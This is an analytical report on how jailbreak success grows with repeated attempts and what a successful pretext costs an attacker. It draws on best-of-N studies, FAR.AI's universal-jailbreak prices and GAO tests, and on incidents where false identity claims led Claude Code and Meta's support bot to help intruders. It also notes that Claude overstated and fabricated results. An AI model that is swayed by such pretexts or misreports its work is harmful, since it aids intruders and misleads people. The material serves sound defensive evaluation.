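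When the program varied the text of the requests, GPT-4o gave harmful help on 56% of them within 500 attempts, 22 times the rate for resending the plain text. The ratio was about 3.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Testing only by resending the plain text would have made GPT-4o look far safer than it was against someone willing to make trivial changes.

They then fitted a power law to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast the final rates, at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. For models with high final rates they were consistently too low, so a defender relying on them would underestimate the risk.

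These success rates are out of date. Anthropic has replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet many times, most recently with the models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and GPT-4o is just as dated. Evaluators can still use the design, and the gap in success rates between one attempt and many is still a good reason to do so.

### Forecasting from a smaller test

Ten thousand attempts on every request is a lot of testing, so Feng and colleagues tried to forecast from less. Their best method needs two numbers from a test with n attempts per request: the success rate within n, and the α of the Beta distribution that best fits the count of successes for each request. The forecast for a larger N is then:

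success within N ≈ 1 − (1 − success within n) × (n/N)^α

In the Beta example, the success rate within 100 attempts is 33% and α is 0.25. For 10,000 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.67 × (1/100)^0.25, or 79%, close to the true 78%. With real attacks, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to forecast the success rate within 1,000. Their average error was under 2 percentage points (the paper gives both 1.66 and 1.25), compared with 12 points for a simpler baseline.

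Both more requests and more attempts improve the fit. In simulations with 159 requests, the estimates of α and β from 50 attempts per request were nearly as good as those from 1,000. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted values are specific to the set of requests, attack, model and grader.

They also found that rankings can flip as N grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Hughes and colleagues' random changes succeeded less often on a single attempt than a rival attack called ADV-LLM, but had overtaken it by the 15th. The ranking of two defences can flip in the same way. A defence that always fails on a few requests may look worse in a single-attempt test than one that occasionally fails on every request, but hold up much better against a script that makes many attempts.

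### The dispute over the curve

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) disputes that success follows a power law with a fixed exponent. In its tests on small open models, the exponent kept rising with N. In one case it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 within several hundred to a thousand attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Under a Beta distribution, the exponent also rises at first but should then settle at α.

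Biroli's explanation is that the success rates are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Extremely hard requests are then rarer than under a Beta distribution, so failures disappear faster at large N. Biroli fitted this model to tests with up to 100 wordings per request and forecast the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 wordings. For two Qwen models, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta method of Feng and colleagues.

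A second disagreement was about what happens at very large N. Biroli cites Halder and colleagues, who reported earlier in 2026 that the power law eventually gives way to exponential decay. Biroli attributes this to the limited size of the test set. Once all but the hardest of 400 requests have succeeded, the rest of the curve describes a single request and therefore decays exponentially. When Biroli drew random subsets of the requests, the larger subsets followed the population curve for longer. The Llama 3 8B exception probably has the same cause.

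I would not expect this dispute to be settled by these tests alone.

They cover five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than a commercial assistant. In most of them, Biroli added random noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model. A customer of a hosted assistant cannot do this, though a check with changes to the characters gave a similar pattern. Biroli also set the noise so that typical success rates were between 1% and 5%, and a well-defended assistant may have much lower rates. However, a rising exponent would produce low forecasts like those for the weaker models in the 2024 test, and the GPT-4o curve bent slightly in the same direction.

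The choice of curve matters little for moderate numbers of attempts. On the smaller Qwen model, the Beta and log-normal forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and on the larger one they diverged within a few hundred. Operators who expect thousands of attempts should treat a fixed power law as a low estimate of attackers' success.

None of these smooth curves allows for requests that never succeed. If the true success rate is exactly zero for a fifth of the requests, overall success levels off at 80% however many attempts the attacker makes. A finite test can't distinguish those requests from ones that succeed once in a million attempts, so a forecast far beyond the tested N depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

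### Grading errors accumulate

A grader that sometimes mistakes a refusal for help can make that error on any attempt, so the chance of a false success grows with the number of attempts. If the grader misjudges each refusal with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^N. This is the best-of-N formula with the grader's error rate in place of p. A grader that is wrong about 1% of refusals will report success on 39% of requests within 50 attempts and 63% within 100, even if the assistant refuses every time. At 10,000 attempts, an error rate of one in 10,000 produces the same 63%.

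In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old and small open model, 100 times each. They kept the text the same and used a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. They then graded the answers in several ways.

| How Nguyen and colleagues graded the answers | Requests with at least one success in 100 attempts |
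|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
| A classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| A language model scoring how specific and convincing the answer was | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | About 42% |

The 100% figure means only that every request had at least one answer without a stock refusal phrase. Some of those answers were incoherent text containing words from the request. In another test by the same researchers, an attack's success rate was 96% when measured by counting refusal phrases, but 2.7% when judged by the stricter language model. Many of the apparent successes on one model only repeated the request in English.

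Even the lower figures are worrying. When Nguyen and colleagues sent the same requests to the same model once each, all three automated methods found no successes. Resampling alone raised the figure from zero to about half, without a pretext or any change of wording. The exact figure is uncertain because no one has independently validated the strict grader for this task, and the human reading followed no fixed criteria.

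People need to check some of the answers that a grader passes, as well as those it flags. In Biroli's tests, one automated grader flagged 4.4% of answers as unsafe and another flagged 0.3%. In a blind audit of 500 answers, human reviewers judged 14% of the first grader's flagged answers to be harmful, compared with 79% of the second's. They also found harm in about 3% of the answers that both graders had passed. Since roughly 95% of all answers passed both graders, the graders may well have missed more harmful answers than they caught. The 3% estimate comes from a small sample and has an uncertainty range of 1% to 9%.

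False successes can also hide real ones by ending the attempts early. In the 2024 experiment, the program sometimes stopped at an answer that a person later reclassified as harmless. The request then counted as a failure, although further attempts might have succeeded. Hughes and colleagues say this is why two of their curves appear to level off. An evaluator should resume the attempts after a false success or, better, run a fixed number on every request regardless of the grader's verdicts.

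Making a fixed number of attempts at each request also lets the evaluator estimate success within 100 attempts without putting a mean p into the formula. If a request succeeds once in 300 attempts, a random selection of 100 of them has a one-in-three chance of including the success. The evaluator works out this chance for every request and averages the results.

### What system cards report

In system cards, the documents in which a developer describes its tests of a new model, Anthropic has published success rates by number of attempts for prompt injection against some recent Claude models. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads. These rates do not apply to false identity claims made by users, because the user is usually the victim of prompt injection, but the way the rate changes with the number of attempts is still informative.

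The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Putting 4.7% into the simple formula gives 38% within ten attempts, which is close to the measured rate, but 99% within 100, which is far too high. Between 10 and 100 attempts, the share of attacks that failed fell from 66.4% to 37%, or to 0.56 times its earlier value. A power law with an exponent of 0.25 happens to predict the same fall, but three data points are too few to establish that the failure rate follows one.

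The results also depend on where the agent is working. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

More recent documents provide less data for plotting success against the number of attempts. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as similar to or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, but gives no success rate within N attempts. For ordinary harmful requests, the summary compares the models' rates of harmless answers in single exchanges. It also describes separate tests of longer conversations, which are not the same as repeated fresh starts. The card for Claude Fable 5.2 has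 a section on prompt injection in agents, according to the list of contents in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives a single robustness score of 0.963, according to VentureBeat. Even if that meant 3.7% of attempts succeed, it would not be enough to calculate the success rate over repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3.7% chance of success on every test case, an attacker would succeed on 98% of cases within 100 attempts. But if attempts always succeeded on 3.7% of cases and never on the rest, the success rate would stay at 3.7% however many attempts the attacker made.

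Testing many attempts doesn't show how likely repeated attempts are to succeed in a given case unless the developer reports results for each case. In one browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment but reported only the share of all attacks that succeeded. If that share were 1%, the attacker could have succeeded once in every environment, or on every attempt in one environment out of a hundred. None of these figures measures how often users' false identity claims succeed, so operators have to measure that themselves.

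### A reporting checklist

- State N, and say whether it counts attempts per request or in total. Give success at several values, such as 1, 10 and 100, and mark any figure that is a forecast.
- Say whether the wording was fixed or varied, how many wordings there were and who or what wrote them. Include the plain request, resent the same number of times, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend.
- Give the temperature, the model version and the instructions the model received.
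- Define success and name the grader. Report how often it mislabels refusals, how many flagged answers people read, and what they found in a sample of the answers it passed.
- Publish the number of successes for each request, including the zeros, along with the mean and the number of requests.

With invented figures, an entry might read: "We tested 40 requests that included a false claim to be a nurse. We tried each request 100 times at temperature 1, with new wording every time. Two people read every flagged answer and 200 others. Of the 4,000 attempts, 40 succeeded (1%). Of the 40 requests, 13 succeeded at least once (33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% to 48%). The two easiest requests produced 24 of the 40 successes."

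## Pricing a successful pretext

If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, an attacker needs a hundred attempts on average to succeed once. The simplest estimate of the price of a success is therefore c/p, where c is the cost of an attempt and p is the success rate. The man with the nurse story pays about 20 cents per attempt, so at a success rate of 1% his answer costs about $20 on average. That figure leaves out the work of checking whether the answer is right and, if he automates the attempts, of writing a script.

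### Adding up the price

The cost of one attempt has four parts:

- **Fees.** Providers charge developers for each token the model reads or writes. On a free or flat-rate account, one more message costs nothing.
- **Labour.** This is the time someone spends writing, sending and reading, multiplied by what an hour of that time is worth.
- **Accounts.** The chance that the attempt gets the account suspended, multiplied by the cost of replacing it.
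- **Tracing.** The chance that the attempt leads back to the person, multiplied by what they would then lose.

Two more quantities come in once an attempt succeeds. Checking an answer costs v, and only a share q of the answers turn out to be right. With S for any one-off preparation, the expected price of one correct answer is:

price = S + (c/p + v)/q

The attacker pays c/p to get an answer and v to check it, and on average has to do both 1/q times.

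The p in this formula must be the success rate for the specific request the attacker wants answered, not an average across requests. Suppose a tenth of requests succeed 10% of the time and the rest never do. An answer to one of the easy requests then costs $2 before checking, and the others never get answered, however much the attacker spends. The 1% average gives a cost of $20, which is wrong for both groups.

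### Typing by hand or writing a script

The table uses invented figures to show what a correct answer costs the man with the nurse story. If he works by hand, each attempt takes half a minute of his time, valued at $20 an hour, plus 3 cents for the risk to his account. A script takes him three hours to write ($60). Each attempt then costs 2 cents for one model to answer and another to grade the answer, plus the same 3 cents for account risk. Either way, checking an answer takes him half an hour ($10), and four answers in five are right. The risk of being traced is set to zero for now.

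| Success rate per attempt | Price by hand | Price with a script |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $15 | $73 |
| 1% | $38 | $79 |
| 0.1% | $263 | $135 |
| 0.01% | $2,513 | $698 |

When he works by hand, his own time makes up more than four-fifths of the price in every row. At a success rate of 10%, he spends most of that time checking. When he uses the script, his time costs about $73 whatever the success rate, so fees and accounts are a large part of the price only when successes are rare, reaching about 90% in the last row.

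The script saves 15 cents per attempt, so it recovers its $60 cost after 400 attempts. For a single question, it is worth writing only if p is below about 0.3%. The script already exists for his next question, so he doesn't have to spend the $60 again.

Automation also adds costs. When the success rate p is 0.1%, a grading model that misclassifies 1% of refusals as help will produce about ten false alarms for each real success, and someone has to read them. Scripts are also easier to notice than people. If the attacker lost a $30 account on one attempt in 100, instead of one in 1,000, the price of a scripted success at the same p would rise from $135 to $473. The risk of being traced can matter as much. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $100,000 adds 10 cents to each attempt, which triples the cost of a scripted one.

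An operator can lower the success rate per attempt (p) or raise the cost of each attempt (c), but has little influence over the attacker's cost of checking (v). When p is high, checking is the attacker's larger expense, so slightly better refusals hardly change the total. When p is below about 1%, each tenfold cut in p makes a success several times more expensive for an attacker who types the attempts by hand.

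### The $9 figure from 2024

In a 2024 best-of-N experiment, Hughes and colleagues put the cost of 100 varied jailbreak attempts on GPT-4o at $8.66, and 49% of the requests succeeded within those attempts. The sum covers the fees for GPT-4o's answers and for the model that graded them. On the cheapest models they tested, grading made up 95% of the bill. The $8.66 does not include the time spent writing the program and reviewing flagged answers by hand, or any allowance for suspended accounts.

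Hughes and colleagues also don't say whether the $8.66 is for one request or for all 159. If it is for one, each attempt cost about 9 cents and each successful request about $18. If it is for all of them, an attempt cost a twentieth of a cent and a successful request 11 cents. The $9 figure could therefore be off by a factor of 159 if quoted as the price of a jailbreak.

A 74% success rate on GPT-4o cost $87, and an 89% rate cost $866. The first 49 percentage points cost about 18 cents each, but the last 14 cost about $55 each because the requests still unanswered were the hard ones.

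### FAR.AI's prices for July 2026

Newer prices come from FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) searched for universal jailbreaks, which can be reused because they work on most requests in a domain. They collected 67 techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums. These include appeals to false authority, but most are not pretexts. The results don't list pretexts separately, so the prices apply to jailbreaks in general.

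Combining the techniques gives more than 100 million possible variants. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester built another 500 by hand. They tested these on the leading models of four companies, using 360 harmful requests divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

Running every variant on every request would have cost too much, so testing had three stages. Each variant was first tested on 8 requests in a domain and advanced if it succeeded on at least 4. It was then tested on 24 new requests and again had to succeed on at least half. Variants that passed both stages were tested on all 72 requests in the domain, and those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal.

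| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had none.

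Expertise greatly reduced the computing needed. Random search tested about 16 variants for each universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5, compared with 1.3 from the expert's list, and 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 2.2. The $58 and $278 figures cover only the random search, so they exclude the expert's time. They also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

Timm and colleagues also tested plain resampling by sending each harmful request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once on 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Claude Fable 5 on none. Anthropic's system blocked every plain request to Claude Fable 5 before the model began to answer, so an attacker could not exploit the randomness of its answers.

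These prices will soon be out of date. Anthropic has already released Claude Fable 5.2, and FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models come out. A new version can also be more vulnerable than the old one in some respects. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks for biology, while the expert's variants had produced ten on Grok 4.3. But across all areas, random search found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3.

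### Screening first, confirming later

The $58 is an average, calculated by dividing the money spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker may need only one, and ten minor variations on one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate the cost of finding the first one. Their hypothetical attacker tests candidates in random order, each on 8 requests. If a candidate succeeds on at least half, the attacker runs a full test of 103 requests, and stops at the first candidate that passes.

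By a standard calculation, 103 is the smallest number of requests needed to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% chance of accepting a bad one and an 80% chance of recognising a good one. This total includes the eight screening requests, so if a share s of candidates passes the screen, the average candidate needs 8 + 95s requests.

The estimated cost is the fee per attempt multiplied by the average number of attempts per candidate, the number of candidates tried for each one that passes, and a correction for near-duplicates. Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, a tenth of candidates get through the screen, one in 50 passes both tests, and near-duplicates double the search. The average candidate then takes 17.5 attempts, and the total is $0.10 × 17.5 × 50 × 2, or $175. Skipping the screen and giving every candidate the full test would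 cost $1,030.

With real data, the appendix gives these estimates for an attacker who screens first:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
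| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Without the screen, a successful pretext costs $719 to $954 against Grok 4.5 in the four domains where that model has a price, and $1,900 to $6,200 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Changing the other settings also changed the prices but never the order of the models, so the ranking is much more reliable than any single price.

Much of the money is spent confirming that a jailbreak works reliably. Someone who wants to reuse it many times has reason to test it on 103 requests, but the man with the nurse story wants one answer and can stop as soon as he gets it. These prices are, in effect, for the person who plans to reuse the jailbreak and can spread the cost over every later use.

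### What "over $14,200" means

The lower bounds come from the rule of three. If n candidates have all failed, we can be 95% confident that an attacker drawing from the same pool would have to test at least n/3 on average to find one that works. Testing n/3 candidates would cost $14,200. If FAR.AI had tested twice as many variants and still found none that worked, the bound would have roughly doubled, even with the same models. The bound is the same for every empty cell in the table, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

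The bound also applies only to the kind of attack that FAR.AI tested, a fixed message sometimes with a scripted follow-up. Timm and colleagues left out dynamic methods, in which the attacker keeps adjusting to the model's responses. They expect these to cost more but to work better against the strongest models, where fixed attacks level off. A person who rewords a false claim after each refusal is using a slow dynamic method, so the table doesn't show that they would have to spend $14,200.

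Grading errors probably make the published prices too high. People labelled 600 answers and found that the automated graders had missed 24% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2% of the failures.

### Scores that count the attempts

Dollar prices depend on fees and wages, so some researchers adjust the success rate for effort instead. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, argue that every extra call to a model gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. A success on the first attempt scores 1 in their metric. A success after K further attempts, out of a permitted maximum of N, scores 1 − 0.2 × (K/N)², and a failure scores 0. The average over all requests is the adjusted success rate.

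The metric was tried on three older open models with three attacks. Scores fell by 7 to 9 percentage points for an attack with up to 250 steps and by 3 to 12 points for one limited to 20 steps, but did not change for a single-step attack.

The third result shows a weakness in the metric: the penalty depends more on the limit the evaluator chose than on how much the attacker did. That attack always used its full 20 steps, so it lost exactly a fifth of its score on every model, which is the largest possible penalty. An attack with a limit of 250 that succeeded after 20 extra steps would lose about a tenth of one percent. An attack that succeeds only on its last permitted attempt still scores 0.8, although a well-monitored service might have suspended the account by then.

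Operators can avoid the arbitrary penalty by reporting how many attempts it took to succeed on a quarter, half and three-quarters of the requests, with "more than N" where the test ended before reaching that share. Anyone can then multiply these numbers by their own cost per attempt. Menon and Cheng mention a related method, *Risk Under Pressure*, that plots risk against the amount of computation an attack uses. That suits attacks that need a lot of computation, but it would miss most of the cost of a lie typed by hand.

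### Twelve hours with each of four assistants

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has provided a rough figure for labour. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes tests of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini that spring. GAO randomly assigned each assistant a scenario, either a mass-casualty bombing or an attack on the electricity grid, and published the results on 18 November without revealing which assistant produced which result.

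All four applied safeguards by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts. The investigators got past these safeguards with what GAO calls common techniques, and obtained a usable plan from each of the four in less than 12 hours. GAO's summary doesn't mention false identity claims among those techniques, so the tests are evidence about persistence in general, not about pretexts.

At the man's rate of $20 an hour, the labour for one plan would have cost at most about $240 for 12 hours of work. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The investigators ran each test only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). One success in one test is compatible with any true success rate above 5%. If all four assistants had the same rate, four successes in four tests would put it above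 47%. Each attempt here is a whole session of up to 12 hours.

GAO put a lot of work into checking. Its investigators did research and surveillance and consulted experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. A criminal could not easily consult the same experts, so for a real attacker v may be higher than the labour of getting the plan.

GAO got a plan from Claude and from ChatGPT, although FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the models behind them. Differences between the tests may explain this. GAO's tests came first, and the companies told it that they had since improved their models and safeguards. GAO's investigators could also spend several hours responding to what the assistant wrote, whereas FAR.AI used fixed messages. Finally, GAO needed only one plan from each assistant, which can be fairly easy to get even when a reusable jailbreak is hard to find. FAR.AI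 required a single method to work on at least 54 of 72 requests.

The companies replied, in statements summarised by ABC News, that they test their systems continually and have several layers of protection. This does not make the GAO result wrong for the spring of 2026, but it does mean that the 12-hour figure should not be treated as current.

### Attackers who posed as security testers

At least two groups of real intruders have used pretexts to get help from an AI assistant. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, a version of Claude for programming, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group's operators claimed that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025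 and spent the next ten days banning accounts as it identified them.

Anthropic does not report how many times the operators tried before Claude accepted their false claim, so the case gives no value for p. The lie got Claude to carry out an estimated 80% to 90% of the operation, at peak rates of several actions per second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The effort of lying was tiny when spread over thousands of requests.

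The individual tasks looked legitimate when judged alone. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, which is evidence for monitoring across attempts, although in this case detection came after the campaign was under way.

In the second case, an attack on the Mexican government, the Israeli startup Gambit Security found conversations with Claude in publicly available evidence. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the user claimed to be pursuing a bug bounty, a reward that organisations pay outsiders for finding flaws. *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, by the security writer Schneier, quotes a news report that Claude first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts.

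The intruder in this case sent more than 1,000 prompts to Claude Code, according to Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*. That total is only a loose measure of persistence, because it covers the whole operation, including the hacking, and nobody has published how many of the prompts were attempts to overcome a refusal. Even if 1,000 of them had been failed lies, typing them at half a minute each would have taken a little over eight hours, or $167 of the man's time. The intrusion lasted from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, so persuading Claude was at most a small part of the work.

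The details are less certain than those in Anthropic's own report. Security Affairs counts ten agencies and a financial institution, while VPNCentral counts nine agencies. SC Media reports that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the alleged breach. Gambit announced that it had raised $61 million when it published its first findings, so it had a commercial interest in publicity. The ban supports the claim that someone misused Claude, but not Gambit's figures for what was stolen.

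In both cases the intruders stood to gain far more than a lie could plausibly cost them, so adding a few dollars to the cost of each attempt would not have deterred them. Detecting them sooner would have limited what they gained.

### The cheapest adequate assistant sets the price

An attacker who wants general knowledge can use whichever model is cheapest to jailbreak. In FAR.AI's estimates, a universal jailbreak for chemical threats costs over $14,200 on Claude Fable 5 and $102 on Grok 4.5. If Grok's answers are good enough, the attacker needs to spend only $102, however much Anthropic improves its safeguards. For biological threats, the cost is above $14,200 on all four models, so switching models would not bring it below that.

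An attacker may pay more for a better answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong assistant's answer is worth $500 to an attacker, while a weaker assistant's answer is worth $400 and costs $40 to get. The weaker assistant leaves the attacker $360 ahead, so the strong one is a better target only if its answer costs less than $140. The strong assistant's operator can drive this attacker away by raising the cost above $140, without having to reach $500, but the attacker can still get most of what they wanted from the weaker assistant.

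OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the threat actors OpenAI bans increasingly appear to combine AI models from several providers. Another edition describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but status reports that the user later asked it to edit suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort employed hundreds of staff and ran AI models on its own computers.

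Models that people can download and run themselves may be the cheapest source of harmful answers, because no provider can suspend the account or screen the requests. In FAR.AI's study, Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a downloadable Chinese model, to draft many of their harmful requests and to write sample answers for the graders. They didn't publish an assessment of how accurate those answers were. If the answers were accurate enough for an attacker, the price of jailbreaking a hosted assistant would matter little for such questions.

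Trying other assistants doesn't help an impostor when only one has the information. If a bank's assistant can look up a customer's balance and no other provider's can, someone falsely claiming to be that customer has to get past the bank's safeguards, so the bank gets the full benefit of strengthening them. Operators should work out which restricted answers only their assistant can give before deciding how much a competitor's weak safeguards matter.

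### Wrong answers and public answers

A successful pretext may be worth little, since a jailbroken model may be wrong and much of what it knows is public anyway. The formula can test both objections. Another attempt is worthwhile while p × (qV − v) exceeds c, where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, q is the chance that the answer is right, V is the value of a right answer, v is the cost of checking an answer and c is the cost of an attempt. For the man with the nurse story, V is $500, v is $10, q is 80% and c is 20 cents, so he breaks even at one success in 1,950 attempts, compared with one in 2,500 when checking was free and every answer was right. If half the answers were wrong, he would still need only one success in 1,200, so errors at that rate offer an operator very little protection.

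There is also less reason now to expect errors in the answers. Timm and colleagues cite earlier research in which jailbreaks made models less capable, and a 2026 study in which this effect disappeared as models improved. They did not measure the accuracy of the answers in their own tests.

The effort of checking is a stronger part of the objection. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results during the espionage campaign and sometimes made them up, including login details that did not work, so the intruders had to validate everything. But trying a login or running a piece of code is quick. If the only way to check a dosing limit is to find the official table, then checking takes as much effort as looking it up, and the assistant's answer adds nothing.

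Public information can still be worth paying for if finding it takes long enough. According to GAO, the information in its four attack plans wasn't new, but the assistants put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. Two 40-hour weeks at $20 an hour cost $1,600, so getting a plan in 12 hours saves over $1,300 before the cost of checking it. At the same hourly rate, a single fact that takes half an hour to look up is worth at most $10. If checking it costs $10 and the answers are 80% accurate, qV − v is at most 0.8 × $10 − $10 = −$2, so the person would lose money even if every attempt were free and succeeded.

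An operator who refuses to give out such a fact therefore protects very little from a rational attacker, and also turns away nurses who ask for it. But not everyone checks the answer they get, so a wrong dose, though worthless as information, can still kill a patient.

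## Accounting for pretexts that are shared and patched

The prices so far assume that each person finds a working pretext alone. But someone who finds one can post it in a chat group, and everyone who copies it skips the search. Unlike a forged prescription, which the pharmacist keeps, a pretext can be reused. It works equally well for everyone who sends it because all copies of a model react alike, though it will sometimes fail because answers are partly random. It keeps working this well until the developer notices it and changes something.

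### What each user pays

Let C be the cost of finding the pretext and K the number of people who each use it once. Let r be what each of them still pays to use it, including fees, the risk to their account and any checking. Together they spend C + Kr, so:

average price = C/K + r

FAR.AI's random search cost about $278 for each universal jailbreak on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If 1,000 users share one, the average cost per user is 28 cents plus r. If r is 20 cents, the cost of one attempt for the man with the nurse story, the average is 48 cents, compared with $278.20 for a lone user.

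Sharing saves much less when the target is a person. Suppose it also costs $278 to work out a story that fools one pharmacist, and 1,000 people learn it. Each of them still has to perform it for a different pharmacist, at $130 a trip. The average cost falls from $408 to about $130 and can't go lower, however many people know the story. Each person also needs nerve and some acting ability, which learning the story doesn't provide.

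The 28-cent figure excludes the time spent finding the shared text. At $20 an hour, ten minutes of reading forums costs $3.33, about twelve times as much. An operator therefore gains little from estimating C precisely for a popular pretext.

The average also doesn't show how the cost is divided. A finder who gives the pretext away pays the whole $278, while the other 999 users each pay only r.

If each use of a pretext has probability d of leading the developer to notice and fix it, the pretext lasts 1/d uses on average, and each use's share of the discovery cost is C × d. At d = 1/1,000, that share is again 28 cents. To raise it to $10, the developer would have to fix the pretext after about 28 uses on average.

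### The Instagram takeovers of 2026

In March 2026, Meta announced that all Facebook and Instagram accounts would get an AI support assistant that could reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. People then falsely told the assistant that they owned other people's Instagram accounts and used its help to take them over.

Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. It lists 20,225 people as affected. SecurityWeek points out that the true number may be lower, because Meta counted some accounts whose owners may have reset the password themselves.

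The method may be older than the filing suggests. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites 404 Media reporting that Telegram users had discussed it since March. It reached a wider audience on 31 May, when instructions spread through several Telegram channels. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video from pro-Iranian hackers that purportedly showed the whole process. That weekend, intruders defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior Space Force official. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) reports that takeovers rose during the short period when the method was public.

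Meta discovered the problem on the day the instructions spread. It has not said how, but the timing suggests that publicity ended a method that had worked quietly for six weeks.

Nobody has published what the method cost to find, but even $10,000 would come to only 49 cents for each of the 20,225 accounts. The hackers claimed that the short account names they had stolen could be resold for more than half a million dollars.

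Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says that the assistant worked as intended. Meta blamed a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address a person supplied belonged to the account. On 31 May Meta switched the tool off and cancelled the outstanding password-reset links. It also made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity before logging in again, and promised to repair the email check before bringing the tool back.

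Some people doubted that this had worked. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that on 2 June more users said they had lost their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. Neither is strong evidence, because an owner may notice a theft days later, and people who sell stolen accounts have a reason to claim that the method still works.

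Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, argued that Meta had probably blocked this one tactic but that nobody can block such tactics as a class. He concluded that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this job. His argument is a good one against letting a model decide who owns an account, but it is weaker against the arrangement that Abbas and Xu recommend, in which ordinary software decides. If the software sends reset links only to an address already on file, a liar cannot redirect the link by telling a better story.

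Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to the owner's phone, gave this kind of protection during the attack. The hackers said their method failed on accounts that used it.

### Public collections of jailbreaks

The best record of how people share jailbreaks comes from the early years of ChatGPT. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. Some of the jailbreaks claimed a special authority or mode, but most were not false stories about the user, so the study is evidence about how people share jailbreaks in general.

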